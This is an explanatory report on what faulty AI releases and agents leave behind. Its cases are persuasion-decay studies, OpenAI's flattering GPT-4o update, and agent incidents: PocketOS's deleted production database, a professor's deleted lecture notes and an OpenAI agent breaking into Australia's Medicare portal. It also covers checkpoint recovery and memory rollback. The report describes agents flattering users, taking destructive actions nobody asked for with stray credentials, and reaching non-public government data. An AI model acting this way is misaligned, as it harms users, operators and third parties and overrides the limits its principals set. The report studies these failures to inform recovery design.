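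A preliminary test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured decay over a shorter period. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and three weeks later the difference was 0.101.

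| Study | Subject of the conversation | Time before retest | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | a conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | no detectable loss |
| Velez and colleagues, preliminary test | social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

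The decay seems to slow down. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The measured 14% suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and issues. The 14% is also uncertain, because the margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

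It is unclear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the AI's success against conspiracy theories depended on factual evidence and arguments. The effect survived when the researchers halved the length of the replies or used a single message instead of a conversation, but it shrank substantially when they told the AI to persuade without facts. However, the AI in the political experiments also relied on facts, so the use of facts can't be the whole explanation. The difference may arise because people keep hearing new arguments about immigration or taxes, whereas few hear anything further about their own conspiracy theory.

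A chatbot's passing remarks change opinions much less than a conversation on the subject. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). Four in ten of those users never encountered the subject. The researchers had planned another test four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

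A faulty release that occasionally includes a slanted remark in its conversations may therefore have little effect on most users' opinions. The effect on the shop's customers may be larger if they asked about the warranty and got a direct answer.

### Whether fading or correction is enough

One could argue that false beliefs are not a lasting effect of a release, because most fade on their own and the operator can correct the rest. There is fairly strong evidence that correction works. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure of. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory. Participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second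 conversation rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

The correction more than undid the change, but the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had the full text of every conversation, everyone who had been misled was still there, and the correction followed immediately. An operator who discovers a fault a week later has to find the right people and persuade them to read a message. The experiment also did not test whether the correction lasted.

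Users are unlikely to spot false statements themselves. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if what it told them was badly wrong.

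Even when a belief fades, people may have acted on it while they held it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

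The same would be true of a purchase, a resignation or a vote. The objection is reasonable for opinions people don't act on, but weak for advice, because people usually ask for advice when they are about to act.

### The flattering update of April 2025

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users was live for most of five days. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had said a month earlier that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The company has not said how many of them used the faulty version or how many asked it for personal advice.

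OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, on 29 April and 2 May. Neither reports that the company contacted users or measured what they believed or did afterwards. Outside researchers would have found this hard to measure because only OpenAI's records show who used the update and when.

The persuasion experiments are an imperfect guide to what happened to these users. In most of them the AI argued against what people thought, whereas the update agreed with people and encouraged them. The closest comparison comes from the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which some participants talked to an AI that supported a theory they already found half-credible. They rated its arguments stronger than those of the AI that argued against the theory (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more.

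People may therefore be least likely to complain about an AI that misleads them in ways they like. OpenAI's experience fits this, since its early trial of the update looked favourable and it later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Someone who quit a job that weekend with the update's encouragement might have changed their mind by June, when its influence had worn off, but by then the employer could have hired somebody else. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, but with this many users, the total could be large even if they arose in only a tiny fraction of conversations.

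### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users also keep habits and attachments, so withdrawing a system can itself harm them. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing it as losing a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

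OpenAI could reverse the removal because it still had the weights. The restoration was exact in the program layer, but it couldn't undo the days users had spent without the model or bring back their confidence that it would still be available the following month.

GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by then, plenty of time to form a habit. Even a few weeks of use can measurably change people's attitudes. Participants in a study by Velez and colleagues used a new chatbot for four weeks before the main experiment. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. The increases were small, and the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot, but it was not designed to be a companion.

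This gives an operator another reason to withdraw a faulty version early. If people enjoy the fault, as many probably enjoyed the flattery, they will miss it more after a year of use than after five days. A quick withdrawal can still hurt someone who relies on a system every day, so advance notice is preferable when the fault isn't dangerous. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which is hundreds of thousands of people for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

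### The customers with the wrong warranty terms

Suppose the shop's assistant told 40 customers that a £200 coffee machine had a five-year warranty, when the real warranty lasts two years. Ten of them bought the machine because of the longer warranty.

The shop should correct the statement itself, since corrections work better when they come from the original source. It should also explain the mistake, because only asking customers to disregard the earlier email leaves a gap in their explanation, like the one people in the warehouse experiment filled with the flammable liquids. It would be better to tell customers that the assistant quoted the warranty for a more expensive model and that this machine has a two-year warranty, so that they have both the correct figure and a reason for the wrong one.

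This is probably enough for the 30 who bought nothing. The other ten own a coffee machine they might not have chosen, and learning the correct terms does not change that. The shop can offer them a free return or honour the five years.

Suppose a returned machine loses £60 of its resale value. If three of the ten customers return theirs, the shop loses £180, and the other seven keep a machine with a shorter warranty than they were promised. If the shop honours the five years instead, it pays for repairs in the three extra years. If each machine has a 10% chance of needing an £80 repair in that time, the expected cost is £8 per machine, or £80 for all ten.

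Honouring the promise is cheaper in this example, and it also makes the assistant's statement true. Few false beliefs can be repaired so completely. But the shop has to keep a record of the promise for five years, long after it has replaced the assistant and perhaps deleted the transcripts. Otherwise a customer whose machine fails in the fourth year will hear from a newer assistant that the warranty has expired.

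The shop may not be free to choose. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had bought full-price tickets after a death in the family. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that the passenger could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and that another page of its website gave the correct rule. A British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a warranty.

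The mistake is harder to repair if the assistant understated the warranty. Suppose it told a customer that the machine was covered for one year, and the machine broke after 14 months. The customer threw it away and bought another, although the shop would have repaired the old one for free. Honouring the assistant's terms would not help, and correcting them now would be too late to save the machine. The shop could refund the cost of the replacement, but it would first have to search its transcripts to find the customer, because someone who thinks their warranty had run out has no reason to complain.

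## How AI agents enlarge the set of lasting effects

If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that their coffee machine is out of warranty, the customer loses nothing until they act on it, for example by throwing the machine away. They might check the receipt first or wait until the weekend, which gives the shop time to send a correction. An agent that makes the same mistake can reject the repair request, cancel the courier and close the case within seconds, without the customer doing anything.

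Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a chatbot's errors informational and an agent's errors operational. They describe a chatbot user who reads the answer, notices the error and discards it, so nothing outside the conversation changes. This is optimistic, since users in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims. But even a user who believes a false answer must decide to act on it before it has any further effect, whereas an agent can act on an error without waiting for a user to decide.

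They also point out that agents usually proceed silently when information is missing. If the shop's assistant guesses which of two orders a customer means and refunds one of them, the log shows an ordinary refund and no trace of the guess. The shop would have to recheck every refund to find the mistaken ones.

### Five ways an agent's mistakes spread further

Each tool an agent has can connect it to another system where it can leave lasting effects. The shop's assistant left effects in the order database, the email service and the payment system because it had tools for all three. Tools may also reach further than the user expects. In September 2026, someone told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows folder link, which makes one folder appear inside another, and deleted roughly 48,000 real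 files, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

An agent can also do a lot before anyone notices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that those 48,000 deletions took just over 100 seconds, or more than 450 files a second. At that rate, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost over 4,000 files. An ordinary script can delete files just as fast, but a person can read it before running it.

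Some agents work unattended for long periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are probably paying attention. Interrupting an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken.

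An agent chooses its actions at run time, so developers may not have prepared a way to reverse them. The developer of a saga knows every step in advance and can write a compensation for each. But an agent asked to fix a login error might change a setting, reinstall a program or delete a database, and no developer can anticipate every choice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an example from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, where an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire database table. They also note that later steps build on earlier guesses. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step two, anyone repairing the damage has to work through every step that followed.

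An agent that finds and uses a stray credential can damage the backups as well as the original files. Credentials are passwords and similar codes that give a program access to a service, and people often leave them in files on their computers. Suppose the shop asks an agent to clear out old product photos, and the agent finds an administrator's password that also opens the folder of nightly snapshots. If the agent treats the snapshots as old files and deletes them, the shop loses both the photos and the copies it could have restored them from.

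Finally, other agents may act on the first agent's output. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly records 50 kettles as returned. A stock agent offers them for sale, a purchasing agent cancels the next delivery, and a marketing agent emails 2,000 customers about them. Correcting the stock record reverses only the original mistake. Searching the other three agents' logs for errors won't reveal the remaining effects, because those agents acted sensibly on the information they had. Gray's databases avoided this problem by hiding unfinished changes from everyone else, but separate agents connected by email and shared records have no such protection.

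Ordinary programs also trigger one another, though their behavior is easier to predict. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that individually safe tool calls can cause harm when chained, because no step checks whether the previous one succeeded. The incidents described below each involved a single agent, so they provide no evidence of how often mistakes spread between agents.

### The PocketOS database

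PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database those companies were using. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume contained the production database,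 and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

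These records were external effects of the lost bookings. Other companies held them, so the deletion could not remove them. The payment company still had the details of customers who had signed up in the previous three months, so it kept billing them even though their accounts were missing from the restored database.

On 27 April, after Crane wrote the post, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Abdelwahab doesn't state outright which copy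 Railway used, or how PocketOS combined the recovered database with bookings made since the weekend.

PocketOS therefore seems to have got all its data back. Restoring the data did not undo the disruption to the weekend, the hours spent rebuilding bookings by hand, or any rentals that its customers lost in the meantime. A complete copy had probably existed throughout, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and rental companies with customers waiting at the counter could not use the copy.

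Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. But according to Abdelwahab, more restricted tokens did exist, though the process for creating one did not make the choice clear. On either account, a busy developer would end up with a token that had far more power than the job required.

Another Railway customer, denseflux, described in a post on the company's forum, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, asking an agent to set up a second program alongside an existing application. The agent created a new database for the program but connected the program to the production database instead, which overwrote the data. The customer was on a cheaper plan without backups. Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this", and denseflux expected to spend many hours, if not days, re-entering it all. If Railway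 keeps disaster backups for everyone, a usable copy may have existed here too, but the customer could not restore it.

### A year of lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that the files were later recovered from Dropbox, a service that stores copies of files online. Cross adds that the recovery was possible only because the agent could not reach Dropbox's version history.

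The mistake resembles the one at PocketOS, since both agents deleted important data during a minor task. Baude recovered faster by using an independent copy, without having to wait for a provider to investigate. Nothing about a request to renumber pages suggests that important data is at risk, so few people would make a special backup first.

Some losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of editing on a finished season. Re-editing the season would compensate for the loss but not restore the original edit, because the editors would have to make thousands of small choices again and would not make them all the same way.

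### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Services Australia's Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data.

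Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The last two dates in this table come from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old runs. |
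| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email during a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness. |
| 24 September | News reports cover the government's disclosure of the breach. |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises. |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. These findings come from OpenAI's review of its own agent, and the company had an interest in finding little harm. If they are right, there was almost nothing to restore, and Services Australia could delete the test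 file and fix the weakness.

Rollback couldn't undo the reading of the non-public files, though OpenAI could delete any copies once investigators no longer needed them as evidence. Restoring trust may take longer than repairing the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

Services Australia did not hear of the breach for 83 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to document it and another 29 to send the email. During that time, someone else could have found the same weakness and used it to do more harm. No practical holding period, such as the four hours in Brown and Patterson's email store, would have covered a fault that took almost two months to find.

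Neither rolling back a release nor using a canary release would have helped, because the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent reached a foreign government's server before it had any users. An operator that lets an agent use the internet during testing has to treat the test as a possible source of external effects.

### Whether people would have done the same

People with the same access as AI agents make the same kinds of mistake. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab meant to clear the data from a secondary database server but deleted it from the main one. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but most of the data was already gone. Several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work. GitLab restored the database from a copy an engineer had made for another purpose about six hours earlier. The company estimated that it had lost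 about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Fast data loss, poor backups and lucky recoveries therefore predate AI agents, and GitLab permanently lost more data than PocketOS seems to have lost. A database server carries out a valid instruction whether a person or an agent sends it, and an independent backup is equally useful after a mistake by either. The PocketOS deletion is also hard to blame entirely on the agent, because a token for managing web domains could delete a database.

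Abdelwahab argues that agents nevertheless act faster than people, take more steps, and stray further from what they were asked to do. In this view, a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Abdelwahab offers no measurements, and Railway, which had just temporarily lost a customer's data, had an interest in drawing attention to the agent.

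Anthropic's data suggests that stopping may not be rare for agents. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The data doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments, and an agent that asks many useful questions could still delete a database without asking.

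Training and testing may also push agents to continue when a person would stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that tests which count completed tasks reward an agent for guessing when it lacks information. They cite one study in which automated graders gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often agents continue in such cases.

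Agents may cause more damage overall than people, even if they are more careful, because they do more. Suppose an agent makes half as many mistakes per action as an employee but carries out ten times as many actions. It will make five times as many mistakes. Whether the company benefits depends on how much useful work the extra actions achieve and how many of the mistakes it can repair. If the agent did only as much work as the employee, it would make half as many mistakes, and the company would be better off.

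### How common irreversible actions are

The reported incidents are a poor guide to how often agents cause lasting effects. Journalists cover a deleted database because it is unusual, but they don't report on agents that complete routine tasks correctly, such as renumbering pages. Baude publicised the lost lecture notes to warn others, and Crane went public to put pressure on two suppliers.

Incidents can also go unreported, because companies often prefer not to disclose data losses and some may not know about them. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Across that many runs, even very rare behaviour produces some cases. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten.

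Anthropic's autonomy study provides a better basis for calculating rates in ordinary use. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, taken from the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. Claude read each call with the instructions and conversation before it, and classified it by risk, how independently the agent was working, whether any safeguards were in place and whether the action could be undone.

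Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The researchers checked and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so they treat these estimates as upper limits. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

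The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Since an agent may make dozens or hundreds of calls in one task, the share of tasks with an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%. If every call independently had the same chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a task of n calls would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ.

If calls were independent, the chance of making at least one irreversible call would be about 8% for 10 calls and 55% for 100. Real calls are not independent, so these figures are only a rough illustration. An agent that edits code might make thousands of calls without doing anything irreversible, while one that answers customers' emails does something irreversible in nearly every task.

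The mix of tasks in the sample probably lowers the estimate. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, and an edit to a file is usually easier to undo than a sent email. An agent may also edit the same files many times during a long task, so sampling individual calls gives such tasks extra weight. The share could rise as businesses use agents more for sales, finance and customer service.

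Claude also could not see everything that determines whether an action is irreversible, such as whether a company has good backups. Railway recovered the data lost in the PocketOS deletion, which would probably have looked irreversible to anyone reading the call. Conversely, changing a price on a website looks easy to undo, even though a thousand customers may buy at the wrong price before anyone corrects it. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real consequences, and the researchers couldn't tell whether apparent financial trades had gone through. For privacy reasons, they could not read the conversations to check Claude's classifications, though they validated the method on Anthropic's internal data where they could. The study also covers only one company's models.

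With these limits, the 0.8% is reasonable evidence that irreversible actions made up a small share of what agents did with Claude at the time. It is little guide to their total number, which also depends on how much people use agents. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If agents take twice as many actions and the irreversible share stays the same, the number of irreversible actions doubles too.

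The 0.8% figure counts irreversible actions whether or not they cause harm. Most emails to customers, for example, are probably correct. If one in 1,000 irreversible actions is a mistake, agents make about eight irreversible mistakes per million tool calls, and if one in 20 is, they make about 400. Anthropic does not estimate what share of these actions are mistakes. A company that keeps good logs could estimate it for its own agents by checking a random sample of the emails and payments they have sent against what the customer had asked for.

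## Restoring an agent whose earlier actions remain in the world

A company can check its agents' payments against its customers' requests only if the agents recorded them, and an agent that crashes may not have. Long tasks often stop partway because a server restarts, an outside service stops responding, or the agent has to wait overnight for a manager's approval. Developers therefore save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress so that it can resume without starting again. An agent that returns to a checkpoint has no record of what it did after the checkpoint, although those actions still happened.

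### An invoice paid twice

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent has to pay a supplier £1,800 for kettles, on invoice 2207.

1. The agent reads the invoice, and its software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent writes a payment request with the reference "Invoice 2207, kettles". The software computes an idempotency key from the text of the request, and the bank pays.
3. The agent's server crashes before it saves the bank's confirmation.
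4. The server restarts and loads the checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid.
5. The agent writes the request again, this time with the reference "Kettles, inv. 2207". The different text produces a different key, so the bank pays another £1,800.

The bank correctly processed the second payment, since a new key normally means a new payment. The agent's records show only one payment, so the shop may not find the second until someone reads the bank statement. In tests with simulated services, *ACRFence* found duplicates in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not.

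Older recovery methods avoid this by replaying events exactly, as with Ann's kettle. They assume that a program behaves predictably except at certain events, such as the arrival of a message. For each of these events, the system logs a determinant, which Elnozahy and colleagues define as all the information needed to replay it. A recovering program therefore produces an identical payment request, including its key, so the bank recognises the repeat.

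A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to differently worded requests. The software therefore has to log the model's reply as it would any other unpredictable event. After the crash, the shop's software asked the model to write a new request. If it had saved the original before sending it, it could have sent the same text again. Language models can work with the older methods as long as the software replays their saved replies.

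### Sending the request again or checking first

An agent that gets no reply from the bank can't tell what happened. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) lists five possibilities: the action never took effect, took effect once, will take effect late, took effect in part, or took effect more than once. Repeating the request under its original idempotency key is safe in all five cases, provided the service resumes any interrupted batch where it stopped.

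If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check recent payments and pay only if the invoice is missing. This works only if the first payment is already listed. If the bank takes ten minutes to list a payment and the agent checks after one minute, the agent will pay twice. The supplier may send the second £1,800 back, but the study still counts this as a duplicate, because the shop was without the money in the meantime and had to ask for it.

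Agents also make such mistakes without returning to a checkpoint. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to make several changes at once. When one of these programs failed partway, the agent rewrote it and carried on. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did harm that was still there at the end of the run. After adjusting for sampling, they estimated the rate at 24.6%. This rate applies only to programs that had already failed partway, not to all agent tasks.

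Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Trofimov and Novikov also worked out what would have happened if the software had computed a key from each request's content. The key would have caught every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It could not have caught a wrong order, which has no earlier copy to match. In 30 episodes it would also have matched changes that the task required, as could happen when a customer wants two identical orders.

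For an invoice, the shop could compute the key from the supplier's account number and the invoice number. Rewording the request would then not change the key. But if the shop pays an invoice in two instalments, each instalment needs its own key, so someone has to decide what counts as the same payment.

Preventing duplicate payments still leaves the agent unsure whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately interrupted agents' actions. The complete system kept a ledger of actions, used keys, and queried the outside service for each action's outcome, a step called reconciliation. It repeated none of 200 actions after a crash, while each of two simpler systems repeated 117. With reconciliation switched off, the system still made no duplicates but could not determine the outcome of any of 100 actions that had taken effect before a crash. Such an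 agent might tell a supplier that a payment is still to come when it has already arrived. Xu used 24 invented cases, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### What a resumed workflow should guarantee

Most developers don't write the code for checkpoints themselves. They use a framework, a ready-made library for building agents, and rely on it to resume correctly. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six properties that a framework should have:

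- **Prefix continuation:** the run continues from the last saved state, without starting over from its initial values.
- **Effect exactly-once:** resuming does not repeat the outside effects of completed steps.
- **Fork determinism:** if someone deliberately returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new answer counts.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the framework refuses to save data that breaks the program's own format rules.
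- **Consume-once:** one approval authorises one action, even if the approval arrives twice.
- **Recovery determinism:** two recoveries from identical records make the same choices about what to skip and what to run again.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose a manager approves the £1,800 payment and a second "yes" arrives for the same checkpoint. It could be an accidental copy of the first message, which the framework should ignore, or the manager may have deliberately gone back to rerun the step. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both cases correctly unless the message includes something to tell them apart, such as a number that changes with each new decision.

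Khan tested five frameworks in the versions current in July 2026, with short fixed programs replacing the language model to make the results repeatable. Khan used a record outside the framework to count how often each effect happened.

| Framework | Result when a run resumed |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | skipped completed steps after a pause for approval, but repeated them after a crash |
| CrewAI | repeated completed steps after a crash |
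| LlamaIndex Workflows | repeated nothing with one design, but repeated earlier steps with another, as its manual warns |
| pydantic-graph | refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | repeated nothing, though Khan tested only three of the six properties |

According to CrewAI's documentation, its checkpoint feature resumes "without re-running completed work". In the test, the framework reran a completed step, but it also rebuilt its own totals from the beginning, so the final total was correct. Only the outside record showed that the effect had happened twice. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, and a developer who checked only the program's records would have concluded that recovery worked.

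When two processes delivered the same approval to LangGraph at almost the same moment, the approved action happened twice in all ten trials. With 16 processes, it happened 16 times. LangGraph ignored a duplicate approval that arrived after the run had finished, but a duplicate can get through while the approved step is still running. A step that waits several seconds for a payment service is therefore vulnerable for that long.

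LangGraph also ignored changed answers. Khan repeated this test with two of Anthropic's Claude models, and in all 80 runs, a second, different decision at the same checkpoint produced the first decision's result. A manager who went back and changed a "yes" to a "no" could therefore trigger another payment.

Khan also ran the main tests on DBOS, a durable-execution engine, which is software designed to keep long-running programs going through crashes. DBOS saves the result of each step and replays it on recovery, much as the older methods do, and it passed every test. It took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but this difference hardly matters if the manager took an hour to approve.

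These results show that the failures can happen, but Khan makes no claim about how common they are. Khan also wrote a tool that repairs some of them in LangGraph, and so had some incentive to find faults. But several of the tests reproduce problems that users had already reported, and the outside record leaves little room for interpretation. The frameworks change quickly, so developers should test the version they use by stopping it just after a payment and counting the payments received.

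### Notes that outlive the model

After a crash, the same model resumes from an earlier checkpoint. When an operator rolls back a model's weights, the model changes but the agent's saved records stay as they are.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information saved in earlier sessions. This information can include notes about users, unfinished tasks, permissions, access tokens, conditions for acting without being asked, and records shared with other agents. All of it can be stored separately from the model's weights. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a case in which researchers moved a working agent with its long-term memory from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

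Suppose the shop's new assistant, besides giving customers the wrong warranty terms, did three more things before the shop withdrew it:

- It saved a note that the coffee machine has a five-year warranty.
- It scheduled an email for Friday inviting buyers to register for the five years.
- It asked the marketing agent to advertise the longer warranty.

Rolling back an agent that has a memory may not even stop the fault from continuing. The shop restores the earlier model, which had never made this mistake, but that model finds the note in its memory and tells the next customer that the warranty lasts five years. On Friday it sends the email. The marketing agent was never part of the release, so it goes ahead with the advertisement.

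A canary release won't contain the fault either if all the shop's assistants share one set of notes. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which an evaluator's bias, stored in shared records of earlier work, spread to agents that used the records later. The researchers found no safe level of contamination.

The shop could add a second note with the correct terms, but agents don't reliably follow corrections. In another study that Ding and colleagues cite, agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they had retrieved it. Deleting the wrong note is safer, but the shop would also have to find any summary that includes the claim, and summaries often don't record where each statement came from. Users may not be much help in finding wrong notes, since an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

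Even accurate notes can cause problems after a rollback, because the older model has to read notes that a newer one wrote, perhaps in a shorthand it follows less well. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that memory and models have different lifetimes, and that a store of notes can become too closely tied to the model that wrote it. Rebuilding the notes for each new model is expensive, and the original conversations may no longer exist.

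Researchers have studied how to give agents memory much more than how to roll it back. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving saved information and only 27 (about 6%) offered any form of rollback. None reported how well an agent recovered after its records were corrupted, or what resources the recovery required.

The 27 is a rough count. When a second person classified part of the collection, the two reviewers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is the rarest. They also searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so a more neutral sample would probably have contained a smaller share of works offering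 rollback. The gap between 27 and 269 is still too wide for classification errors to explain.

### What an agent should remember after a rollback

The operator could restore the agent's memory from a snapshot whenever they restore the model. This would be the simplest remedy, but the agent may well repeat a failed attempt that it no longer remembers.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that returns an agent's surroundings to an earlier state but lets the agent keep what it learned. A reviewer, the same language model in a different role, decides whether the current attempt has gone wrong. If so, it chooses the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible. Before the software restores that checkpoint, the model writes down facts about how the environment works, what the attempt achieved,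 and why it failed. It leaves out claims about the current situation because the restoration will make them false.

The clearest comparison uses the model DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| no recovery method | 67.9% |
| restores the surroundings, keeps no lessons | 69.4% |
| keeps lessons, restores nothing | 70.5% |
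| does both | 76.8% |

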